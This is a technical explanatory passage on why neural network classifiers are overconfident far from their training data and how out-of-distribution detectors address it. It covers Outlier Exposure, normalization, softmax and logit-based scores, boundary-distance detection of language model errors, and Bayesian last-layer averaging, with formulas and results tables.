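The second term is smallest when every class gets 1/K. To see what the total rewards, suppose that the network can take any value at each input. Let q_k be the ordinary posterior of class k, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of the training examples and the outliers. Minimizing the loss separately at each x gives

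p_k = [p_in(x)·q_k + λ·p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)].

This is Meinke and Hein's fuller posterior, with the outlier collection as the catch-all density and λ as the prior odds that an input is foreign. Outlier Exposure therefore supplies information that the labelled data can't. But the loss doesn't constrain the network's prediction where neither the training examples nor the outliers have any density.

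The formula also assumes a flexible model. In the two-Gaussian example, with λ = 0.5 and outliers drawn from the earlier catch-all Gaussian (standard deviation 10), the ideal confidence is again 0.88 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (10, 0). A linear classifier can't produce this pattern. Its best fit reduces the slope from 2 to about 0.04, which gives a confidence of 0.51 at the class centre and 0.60 at the remote point. Training on the outliers makes the classifier less confident everywhere, but it is still more confident at the remote point than at the class centre.

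Deep networks are flexible enough to benefit from training on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with Outlier Exposure and tested them on kinds of outliers absent from training. The AUROC measures how well confidence alone separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

| Classifier's training data | Outliers used in training | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
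| CIFAR-10 | Small images from the web | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small images from the web | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | ImageNet-22K, a large photo collection | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Movie reviews | Sentences from Wikipedia | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The choice of outliers mattered a lot. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Variety helped more than quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 clearly improved detection, but increasing it to 50 hardly helped further. About 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked nearly as well as the full set.

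The outliers didn't have to resemble the test inputs. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis. For text, though, making the outliers more like the training data helped, because the network could otherwise separate the two by a superficial cue. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases but made noise slightly harder to detect.

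Later work has confirmed the gains on familiar benchmarks but also found considerable drawbacks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with other photographs as outliers. It became better at detecting most new classes but not handwritten digits, which differ a lot from photographs. Its accuracy on altered versions of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. Teaching a network to be unsure about a wide range of images seems to make it worse at recognizing familiar classes, such as cats, when they appear in an unusual style.

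Another option is to add a reject class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the reject class. The network put bottles and cans in the reject class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. A reject class works for inputs that resemble its training examples, but designers often can't predict what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

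Suitable outliers may also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faulty machines by sound, where recordings of normal operation are plentiful but faults are rare. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers may not capture the fine distinctions between familiar classes and closely related new ones.

*AOE* (2026) criticizes the 1/K target itself. A photograph of a wolf has more in common with a dog than with a truck, and the paper argues that forcing the probabilities to be equal pulls familiar and unfamiliar inputs too close together. Its method instead softens the network's own predictions with a temperature learned during training, and uses the results as targets. This improved detection, but the advantage shrinks when the outliers have little in common with any familiar class, because the softened targets are then nearly equal anyway.

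### Putting a ceiling on the score

The theorem holds because the logits can grow without limit. None of these training methods prevents that, but some network designs do. In radial basis function networks, for example, the units' outputs fall to zero far from the data. Placing a distribution over the last layer's weights can also limit confidence, though in a different way. Normalizing the features or the logits is simpler.

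Layer normalization, a standard component of language models, takes n numbers z₁, …, z_n, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

z̃_j = (z_j − μ) / √((1/n) Σ (z_i − μ)²).

The result always has mean 0 and variance 1, so its length is √n however large the original numbers were. If a linear classifier follows directly, the gap between the logits of classes j and k can't exceed

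||w_j − w_k||·√n + |b_j − b_k|.

For given weights, this is a fixed ceiling, so the network's confidence far from the training data stays below 1. But the ceiling can be very high. With two classes, 512 features, equal biases and a weight difference of length 1, the gap can reach 22.6, which allows a confidence within about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a bound that also takes training into account. They considered infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. If such a network has at least one layer normalization anywhere, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays below a limit set by the training data, however far away the input is. Without one, some training sets make the average output grow without limit as the input moves farther away. They also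 show that the training process matters, because some weights that fit the data just as well give arbitrarily large outputs even with normalization.

In one of their experiments, networks predicted a structural property of proteins larger than any in the training data. Normalization raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50, but made little difference on proteins of familiar size. Ziomek and colleagues stress that a stable prediction can still be wrong, because some quantities do keep growing. A classifier's confidence can also stabilize at a high value. As an input moves away along a line, its normalized features settle at values that depend on the direction, so the confidence may settle at 0.5 in one direction and 0.999 in another.

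A cosine classifier makes this easy to see. The logit of class k is the cosine of the angle between the input's features and the weight vector w_k, divided by a temperature τ. Logits then lie between −1/τ and 1/τ, no two can differ by more than 2/τ, and the confidence can't exceed

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−2/τ)).

| Temperature τ | Largest possible gap | Highest possible confidence with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
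| 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.9996 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

A low ceiling also limits confidence on familiar inputs. This favors a small τ, which makes the ceiling too high to limit confidence much.

In the two-Gaussian example, let the weight vectors be (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and let τ be 1. The normalized classifier's confidence at the class centre (1, 0) is 0.88, which is correct. It is also 0.88 at (10, 0) and everywhere else on the same ray, including (0.1, 0), where the exact posterior is only 0.55. At (1, 50) its confidence falls to 0.51, whereas a linear classifier, calibrated or not, gives that point the same confidence as the class centre. So normalization helps with inputs that are far away in an unusual direction, but not with those that are far away in the same direction as a familiar class.

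In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) normalized the logits themselves, but only during training. They had noticed that ordinary training keeps lengthening the logit vector after the network has classified most examples correctly, much as it lengthens w on separable data. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by τ times their own length before computing the loss, so the network can lower its loss only by changing their direction. Fixing the length limits confidence during training, which keeps the loss above a minimum value. A larger τ raises that minimum and makes training harder, so the researchers chose a τ of 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

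On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images rose from 0.916 to 0.969, with almost no change in accuracy. The ceiling can't explain this gain, because the tests used the original logits without normalization. A ReLU network trained this way still meets the conditions of the theorem, so its confidence tends to 1 far from the training data.

The improvement seems to come from a difference in logit vector length that training produced indirectly. The average length was 1.48 on familiar images and 0.49 on house numbers, compared with 12.80 and 10.91 after ordinary training. When Wei and colleagues penalized long logit vectors directly, the averages were also small, at 1.90 and 1.74, but so close together that the AUROC fell to 0.733.

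The short logits made the network severely underconfident on familiar images. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 67%, because it was right about 95% of the time but its average confidence was only about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.4%, slightly better than the 0.7% for ordinary training. This required scaling up the logits, which also raises confidence on unfamiliar images.

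## Do unfamiliar inputs really land far from the boundary?

Natural out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs often lie closer to the decision boundaries than familiar inputs do, because they lack the patterns that produce large scores. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested was less confident on house numbers than on familiar pictures, and many other natural OOD inputs give similar results. A ReLU network's confidence does approach 1 when an input moves far enough in almost any fixed direction, but changing a photograph of a cat to one of a house number doesn't move the input that far.

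### The maximum-softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a simple detector that flags an input if its highest softmax probability is low. Salehi and colleagues credit this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The table gives some of the paper's results.

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
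|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise (Gaussian) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

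The digit classifier's average confidence on noise was 0.91, which is absurd as a probability, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The film-review classifier was linear and used averaged word vectors, so the effect doesn't require a deep network. The weakest result was for weblogs, which are written much like newspapers. The comparisons left out familiar inputs that the classifier got wrong. Those tend to have lower confidence, so including them would have lowered the AUROC somewhat.

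Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that softmax confidence usually detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. If confidence always rose with distance from the training data, it should do no better than guessing.

### Magnified patterns and missing patterns

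An input can be unusual because it magnifies a familiar pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every feature and every logit by 10, so the confidence rises. In the two-Gaussian example, (10, 0) is the class centre (1, 0) magnified tenfold. Pearce and colleagues argue that low-dimensional pictures are misleading because magnification is the most obvious way to make an outlier in them. Images, text and audio have limited ranges, and it isn't clear that a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. Limited ranges don't fully prevent overconfidence, though. The noise images that Hein and colleagues brightened still got high confidence after clipping.

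An input can also be unusual because familiar patterns are missing. Each feature in a network's last layer responds to some pattern that helped to separate the training classes. If an image contains few of these patterns, most of its features are small. Let z be the feature vector, and suppose that the last layer has no biases. The distance from z to the boundary between classes j and k is then

|(w_j − w_k)·z| / ||w_j − w_k|| ≤ ||z||.

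An input with a short feature vector is therefore close to every boundary, however strange the original image was. If ||z|| is 0.1 and the difference between any two weight vectors has length at most 1, any two logits differ by at most 0.1. With ten classes, the confidence is then at most 0.11.

Several papers report that unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors. *T2FNorm* (2023) gives the same explanation, that an active ReLU signals a specific familiar feature, so an input missing those features has a shorter vector. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that unfamiliar inputs of limited size concentrate around a single point in feature space.

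Pearce and colleagues tested the idea on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black or white pixels. They drew about 100 million of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns at random and looked at those on which the network was most confident. Those patterns were noisy, but they all contained features that resembled digits.

Dietterich and Guyer named this explanation the familiarity hypothesis in 2022. Under this hypothesis, networks recognize unknown images mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Consistent with this, *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that cropped images from other datasets were easier to detect than resized ones for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The paper's explanation is that cropping disrupts an image's overall structure and so leaves fewer familiar features.

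The same hypothesis predicts failures when something new appears alongside familiar patterns. A photograph of a dog wearing an unknown device still has all the features of a dog. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new ones. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *COSTARR* that the last layer makes this worse, because small weights suppress features that don't help separate the known classes, even if those features would help identify an unknown one. Their detector therefore uses the features both before and after multiplication by the weights, and they found in experiments that both were necessary.

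### How the arrangement of classes helps

The direction of the feature vector matters as well as its length. Without biases, the logit of class k is

w_k·z = ||w_k||·||z||·cos θ_k,

where θ_k is the angle between z and w_k. The length ||z|| acts like the inverse of a temperature, so halving it has the same effect as a temperature of 2. The largest cosine measures how closely the combination of features matches a known class.

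A low cosine reliably reduces confidence only if the weight vectors point in well-separated directions. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the training loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. Trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement on tasks with two to 1,000 classes, although the weight vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

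If the weight vectors have length 1 and z keeps the ideal angle to every class except the predicted one, the confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−||z||(cos θ + 1/(K − 1)))).

The table works this out for ten classes.

| Length of z | Confidence if cos θ = 1 | Confidence if cos θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 1 − 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

An input with weak features in an unusual combination gets a confidence of 0.70, compared with 0.9999 for a typical familiar input. Multiplying its features by ten raises the confidence almost to 1, even though the combination is still unusual.

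To check that the arrangement of the last layer's weight vectors matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three of the ten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. Every network classified at least 99.2% of digits correctly. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits was 0.989 when the vectors were fixed in advance with even spacing and 0.986 when they were learned, but only 0.70 to 0.74 when they were fixed in one of three poor arrangements.

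Pearce and colleagues also measured why confidence sometimes fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Detection using the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which did slightly better than the maximum probability, had an average AUROC of 0.884. A density model fitted to the same features raised the average to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 0.042 to unfamiliar inputs far from the boundary and to familiar inputs that are truly ambiguous. They attribute the remaining shortfall of 0.074 from a perfect score to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features.

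The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. For digits, overlap accounted for only 0.005 and the first two causes for 0.032. For CIFAR-100, overlap accounted for 0.175 and the first two causes for 0.020. The overlap figures also include any failure of the density model. *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space* (Cha and Lee, 2025) reports that a linear classifier could separate the features of CIFAR pictures from those of house numbers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. That classifier learned from examples of both kinds, which a detector normally lacks. Still, some of the apparent overlap is probably information that the density model missed.

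Pretraining helped a great deal. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.990 for softmax confidence and about 1.000 for the density model. Those tests were easier in one respect, because the datasets differed widely, with subjects such as satellite images, flowers and pets.

### Drifting towards a constant guess

If an input's features shrink towards zero, the biases determine the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied what that output tends to be in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*. They hypothesize that predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution as inputs become more unusual. This is the single prediction that minimizes the average training loss when the network must ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

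The experiments covered eight image and text datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unusual a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data and took the average probability that the classifier assigned to the correct source. This score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The original network's predictions were generally closer to the constant solution on test sets that were easier to distinguish from the training data.

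Measurements inside the networks suggest why this happens:

1. The weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, which familiar inputs occupy.
2. Less of an unfamiliar input's feature vector lies along those directions, so multiplication by the weights leaves a smaller signal.
3. The loss grows from layer to layer until the biases dominate.
4. The output that the biases produce on their own turns out to be close to the optimal constant solution.

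Kang and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks. Their theorem covers inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't contradict the result that confidence tends to 1 as an input grows without limit. They proved that the output will be small if the features fall outside a narrow set of directions. The evidence that unfamiliar inputs produce such features comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

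Reverting to the constant solution can still produce a confident prediction. If 90% of a medical classifier's training images show healthy tissue, the best constant prediction gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9. A network that reverts to it will classify an unfamiliar image as healthy with a confidence of 0.9.

A different loss can make the constant solution safer. In one experiment, a correct label on a CIFAR-10 picture earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 points, and abstaining earned 0. Always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network trained to predict the reward of each action abstained more often as the pictures got noisier. An ordinary classifier with similar performance on familiar pictures almost never abstained, and earned less as the shift grew.

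There are exceptions. Adversarially altered digits produced longer feature vectors than the originals and moved predictions away from the constant solution. Speckled noise, but not blurring, had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise exaggerated a familiar pattern.

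Short feature vectors aren't a universal sign of unfamiliarity either. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) says that the evidence linking the two comes mostly from simple, heavily overtrained networks and that the link doesn't hold generally. In one strong ImageNet model, vector length varied widely both between and within familiar classes, so a short vector could belong to a familiar class whose vectors are usually short. Long vectors are ambiguous too. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a density model could rate a perfect picture of a cat as unfamiliar because its feature vector is unusually long.

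### Five detectors that read the last layer

The detectors below need no retraining and use a classifier's logits s₁, …, s_K or the features just before them. A higher detector score means the input looks more familiar.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_k |
| Maximum logit | max s_k |
| Energy | ln Σ e^(s_k) |
| ODIN | max p_k at temperature T, after changing x to x + ε·sign(∇ₓ ln p_ŷ) |
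| fDBD | Average distance from z to the boundaries with the other classes, divided by ‖z − μ‖ |

The first three are closely related. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy. The energy, in turn, exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. (Many papers define energy with a minus sign, so that lower values mean more familiar.)

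When classes are similar, the softmax probability can be lower for a familiar input than for an unfamiliar one. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives a photograph of a husky logits of 10 for two similar breeds and 0 for the rest. Its confidence is only 0.50, while an unfamiliar image with one logit of 4 and nine of 0 gets 0.86. Maximum logit correctly scores the husky higher, at 10 against 4, and so does energy, at 10.7 against 4.2. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) makes this case for maximum logit, which outperformed the softmax probability on ImageNet and a large dataset of scenes.

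The advantage depends on familiar inputs having larger logits. If unfamiliar inputs have larger ones, the ranking reverses. For example, as an input is magnified, its maximum logit grows without limit, and so does the magnitude of its energy.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, changes each input value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class ŷ. It relies on this step raising confidence more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. With a linear classifier for two classes, the step can't change how inputs rank by confidence, because it adds the same amount to the absolute value of every score. ODIN can help only if the gradient differs between inputs in a way that helps separate familiar from unfamiliar ones.

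The name fDBD stands for fast decision-boundary-based detector. For predicted class ŷ, its score is

1/(K − 1) · Σ |(w_ŷ − w_c)·z + b_ŷ − b_c| / (||w_ŷ − w_c||·||z − μ||),

where the sum runs over the other classes c and μ is the mean of the training features. A larger distance from the boundary therefore counts as evidence of familiarity, which seems to be exactly the wrong rule for inputs such as (10, 0). Dividing by the distance from μ removes most of the effect of magnification.

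The two-Gaussian example shows what each score can detect. Let the logits be x₁ and −x₁, which give the same probabilities as before, and let μ be the origin.

| Input | Softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), class centre | 0.88 | 1 | 1.13 | 1 |
| (0, 1), familiar but ambiguous | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 10.00 | 1 |
| (1, 50) | 0.88 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
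| (0, 50) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

None of the scores works for all five inputs. Only fDBD separates (1, 50) from the class centre, but it can't separate (10, 0) from the centre, and it gives the ordinary point (0, 1) the same score as (0, 50).

### Results on recent benchmarks

Cha and Lee compared four of these detectors on three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for images that differ clearly from ImageNet, such as textures.

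| Detector | DenseNet | WideResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.841 |
| Maximum logit | 0.887 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| Energy | 0.883 | 0.762 | 0.809 |
| ODIN | 0.879 | 0.641 | 0.760 |

The ranking of the detectors depends on the network. The softmax probability came last on DenseNet but first on the other two networks. This is probably because detectors that use the size of the logits depend on the length of the feature vectors, which behaves differently from model to model.

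On unfamiliar images that resembled ImageNet classes, none of the four exceeded an AUROC of 0.77 on any network. The softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66% to 79% of the unfamiliar ones. On clearly different images, detectors that measure distance to the training data did best for the WideResNet and the transformer, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) ran a broader comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained convolutional networks from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, each on four datasets with 10 to 200 classes and with several training methods. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far, using a separate model to judge similarity. They compared detectors using measures of how many mistakes each lets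 through across all thresholds, rather than the AUROC, and tested which were statistically tied for best at the 5% level.

For the convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit were among the best detectors on near datasets, while fDBD and detectors that compare an input with typical class features tended to do best on more distant ones. The most consistent detectors for the transformer were one that uses gradients and one that measures how well the main directions of the training features can reconstruct an input. Scores computed from the softmax probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images on both types of network.

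Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features matter more than how sophisticated the detector is. Scores that use logits or typical class features work well when each class's features cluster tightly around its weight vector. The fine-tuned transformer's classes formed looser clusters that were less closely aligned with the weights. The tests used fairly small image datasets, so the rankings may not hold for larger models.

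### From unfamiliar images to wrong answers

A language model's last layer is also a linear classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words and word fragments) that could come next. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) applied fDBD to this layer to find wrong answers in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. They reasoned that the layer's input should lie closer to a decision boundary when the model is unsure.

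They restricted the average to the most likely alternative tokens, often 100 or 1,000 out of more than 100,000, because boundaries with irrelevant tokens are less informative. They also replaced the mean feature vector over the training data, which is hard to compute for a language model, with the point where the logits vary least. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose last layer has no biases, that point is the origin. The length of the feature vector then cancels out of the score, which becomes an average cosine between z and the differences between weight vectors.

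The detector averages the score over all the tokens in an answer. The table compares its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers with the AUROCs of perplexity and the maximum softmax probability. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer.

| Model | Task | Perplexity | Maximum softmax probability | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Common-sense questions | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.692 |
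| Llama-3.2-3B | School mathematics | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Algebra, multiple choice | 0.729 | 0.660 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Common-sense questions | 0.619 | 0.499 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | School mathematics | 0.715 | 0.500 | 0.772 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Algebra, multiple choice | 0.717 | 0.508 | 0.782 |

fDBD did best in every row and added less than a millisecond per token. The choice of how many alternatives to include mattered little. On the common-sense questions, the Llama model's AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.69 whether the average covered one alternative or all of them.

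With an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.78, many wrong answers still look more certain than right ones. The inputs are also ordinary test questions, and Liu and colleagues count any incorrect answer as a hallucination. The results are therefore evidence that distance from the boundary helps predict mistakes, not that it helps recognize unfamiliar inputs. The advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where both right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long.

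## Does averaging over uncertain weights fix it?

Every classifier so far has used a single weight vector, but many weight vectors usually fit the same training data almost equally well. Their predictions are similar near that data and differ more as inputs get farther from it. A Bayesian classifier averages these predictions, so it is less confident where they differ. With a linear last layer, averaging keeps confidence below some limit less than 1 however far away the input is, but that limit can be so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference.

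### What the average does

Suppose the weight vectors (2, 0), (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) fit the two-Gaussian data about equally well. Their boundaries are all within three degrees of vertical. At the class centre (1, 0), all three give a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. At (1, 50), their scores are 2, 7 and −3, giving probabilities of 0.88, 0.999 and 0.05, which average 0.64. A calibrator that uses only the score from (2, 0) can't separate the two points, because both score 2.

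A full Bayesian treatment averages predictions over all possible weight vectors. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each weight vector is before training. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each weight vector assigns to the training labels, then rescales the product to give the posterior distribution over weights. The predicted probability is the average of σ(w·x + b) over this posterior.

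### A formula for the averaged confidence

Leave out the bias, and suppose that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The score of an input x is then also Gaussian, with mean m = μ·x and variance v = xᵀΣx. The average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no closed formula. However, there is one for a very similar curve, Φ(s), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below s. This leads to the probit approximation:

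1. Replace σ(s) with Φ(s√(π/8)), which has the same value and slope at s = 0.
2. Average over the distribution of s. The result is exactly Φ(m / √(8/π + v)).
3. Use the replacement in reverse to return to a sigmoid.

The averaged probability is therefore approximately σ(z), with

z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

Since z has the same sign as m, averaging leaves the predicted class unchanged when there are two classes.

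Moving an input t times as far from the origin multiplies m by t and v by t². Once v is large, the 1 under the root hardly matters, and z approaches m/√(πv/8), which doesn't depend on t.

For a single feature whose weight has mean 2 and standard deviation τ, this limit is about 3.19/τ. The table gives the resulting confidence.

| Standard deviation τ | At x = 1 | At x = 10 | Far-away limit (formula) | Far-away limit (exact) |
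|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.99997 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.841 |

Very far from the data, each possible weight gives a probability near 0 or 1, depending on its sign, so the exact average approaches the probability that the weight is positive. The formula's limit is lower because the sigmoid approaches 1 more slowly than Φ does.

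In every row, confidence still rises with distance. The input at x = 10 gets higher confidence than the class centre, so a detector that flags low confidence would still make the same mistake.

### More data raises the ceiling

Each training example narrows the posterior. In the two-Gaussian problem, with a very wide prior, about 15 examples reduce the standard deviation of the first weight to 1, and about 60 reduce it to 0.5. After 1,000 examples it is about 0.12, and the formula's ceiling is 5 trillionths below 1.

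Averaging still helps in other directions. With the same 1,000 examples, it lowers the confidence at (1, 50) from 0.88 for a single weight vector to about 0.65, because a slight tilt of the boundary has a large effect there. At (10, 0), the averaged confidence is still within a millionth of 1.

This near-certainty arises because a thousand examples leave practically no doubt that the first weight is positive, and the model assumes that the log-odds are linear everywhere. Averaging over weights accounts for uncertainty about which linear function is right, but not for the possibility that the log-odds bend beyond the data, as they do for the Cauchy classes, or that the input belongs to neither class.

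### A Gaussian over the last layer

A network may have millions of weights, and their exact posterior isn't Gaussian. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian, which takes little compute and can be done after ordinary training. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well in those directions.

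For logistic regression, the inverse of the covariance is

Σ⁻¹ = I/σ₀² + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, σ₀² is the variance of the prior, and the sum runs over the training examples. Each example narrows the Gaussian along its own feature vector, and does so most when its probability pᵢ is near 0.5. In a direction that no training example's features touch, the variance stays at σ₀².

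For a deep network, one can apply this to the last layer alone and keep the features fixed. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that this is enough to bound the far-away confidence of a two-class ReLU network. Under the probit approximation, the confidence along any ray tends to a limit of at most

σ( ||μ|| / √(πλ/8) ),

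where μ is the mean of the last layer's weights and λ is their smallest variance in any direction.

The proof starts like the one for ordinary ReLU networks. Far enough along a ray, the input stays in one linear region, so its features grow in proportion to distance. The score's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, so their ratio tends to a constant. The mean is at most ||μ|| times the length of the feature vector, and the standard deviation is at least √λ times that length, which gives the bound.

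The proof doesn't require the Gaussian to be a Bayesian posterior. When Kristiadi and colleagues tried a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, confidence far from the training data stayed below 1, but confidence near it no longer followed the structure of the data. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a low limit. If λ is tiny compared with ||μ||², the bound is almost 1.

### Choosing the prior with noise

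The prior variance σ₀² strongly affects the result. A larger value lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar inputs, and a value near zero restores the ordinary network's confidence. If σ₀² were chosen by performance on held-out data, only inputs near the training data would influence the choice.

Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the value that best combined a high probability for the correct labels of held-out examples with near-uniform predictions on images of random noise. The second goal counted a quarter as much as the first. This resembles Outlier Exposure, except that the noise images affect only this value, not the network's weights.

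### Tests on scaled noise

The two-class tests used the two classes hardest to tell apart in each of four image datasets, and 2,000 noise images with their pixel values multiplied by 100. The table gives the mean maximum confidence (MMC), whose minimum is 0.5.

| Two-class problem | Test inputs | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar | 0.963 | 0.905 | 0.764 |
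| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.506 |
| House numbers | Familiar | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.807 |
| House numbers | Scaled noise | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.512 |
| Handwritten digits | Familiar | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.794 |
| Handwritten digits | Scaled noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.675 |

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.995 with the last-layer method, whereas temperature scaling left it at 0.113.

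The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, which was tuned using noise images and then tested on brighter images of the same kind, while temperature scaling used only familiar data. Tuning the temperature on noise too would probably not have made temperature scaling match the Bayesian method, because a temperature high enough to correct the overconfidence on the scaled noise would bring the confidence on familiar images close to 0.5.

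The improvement came with a drop in average confidence on familiar CIFAR-10 images, from 0.963 to 0.764, although the predicted classes stayed the same. The new average is probably too low, because temperature scaling, which aims only at calibration on familiar data, gave 0.905.

The theorem covers only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with ten or 100 classes on noise scaled 2,000-fold. They compared the last-layer method with a more computationally intensive one that places a Gaussian over the weights of every layer.

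| Training data | Chance level | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 |
| House numbers | 0.10 | 0.987 | 0.275 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.371 |

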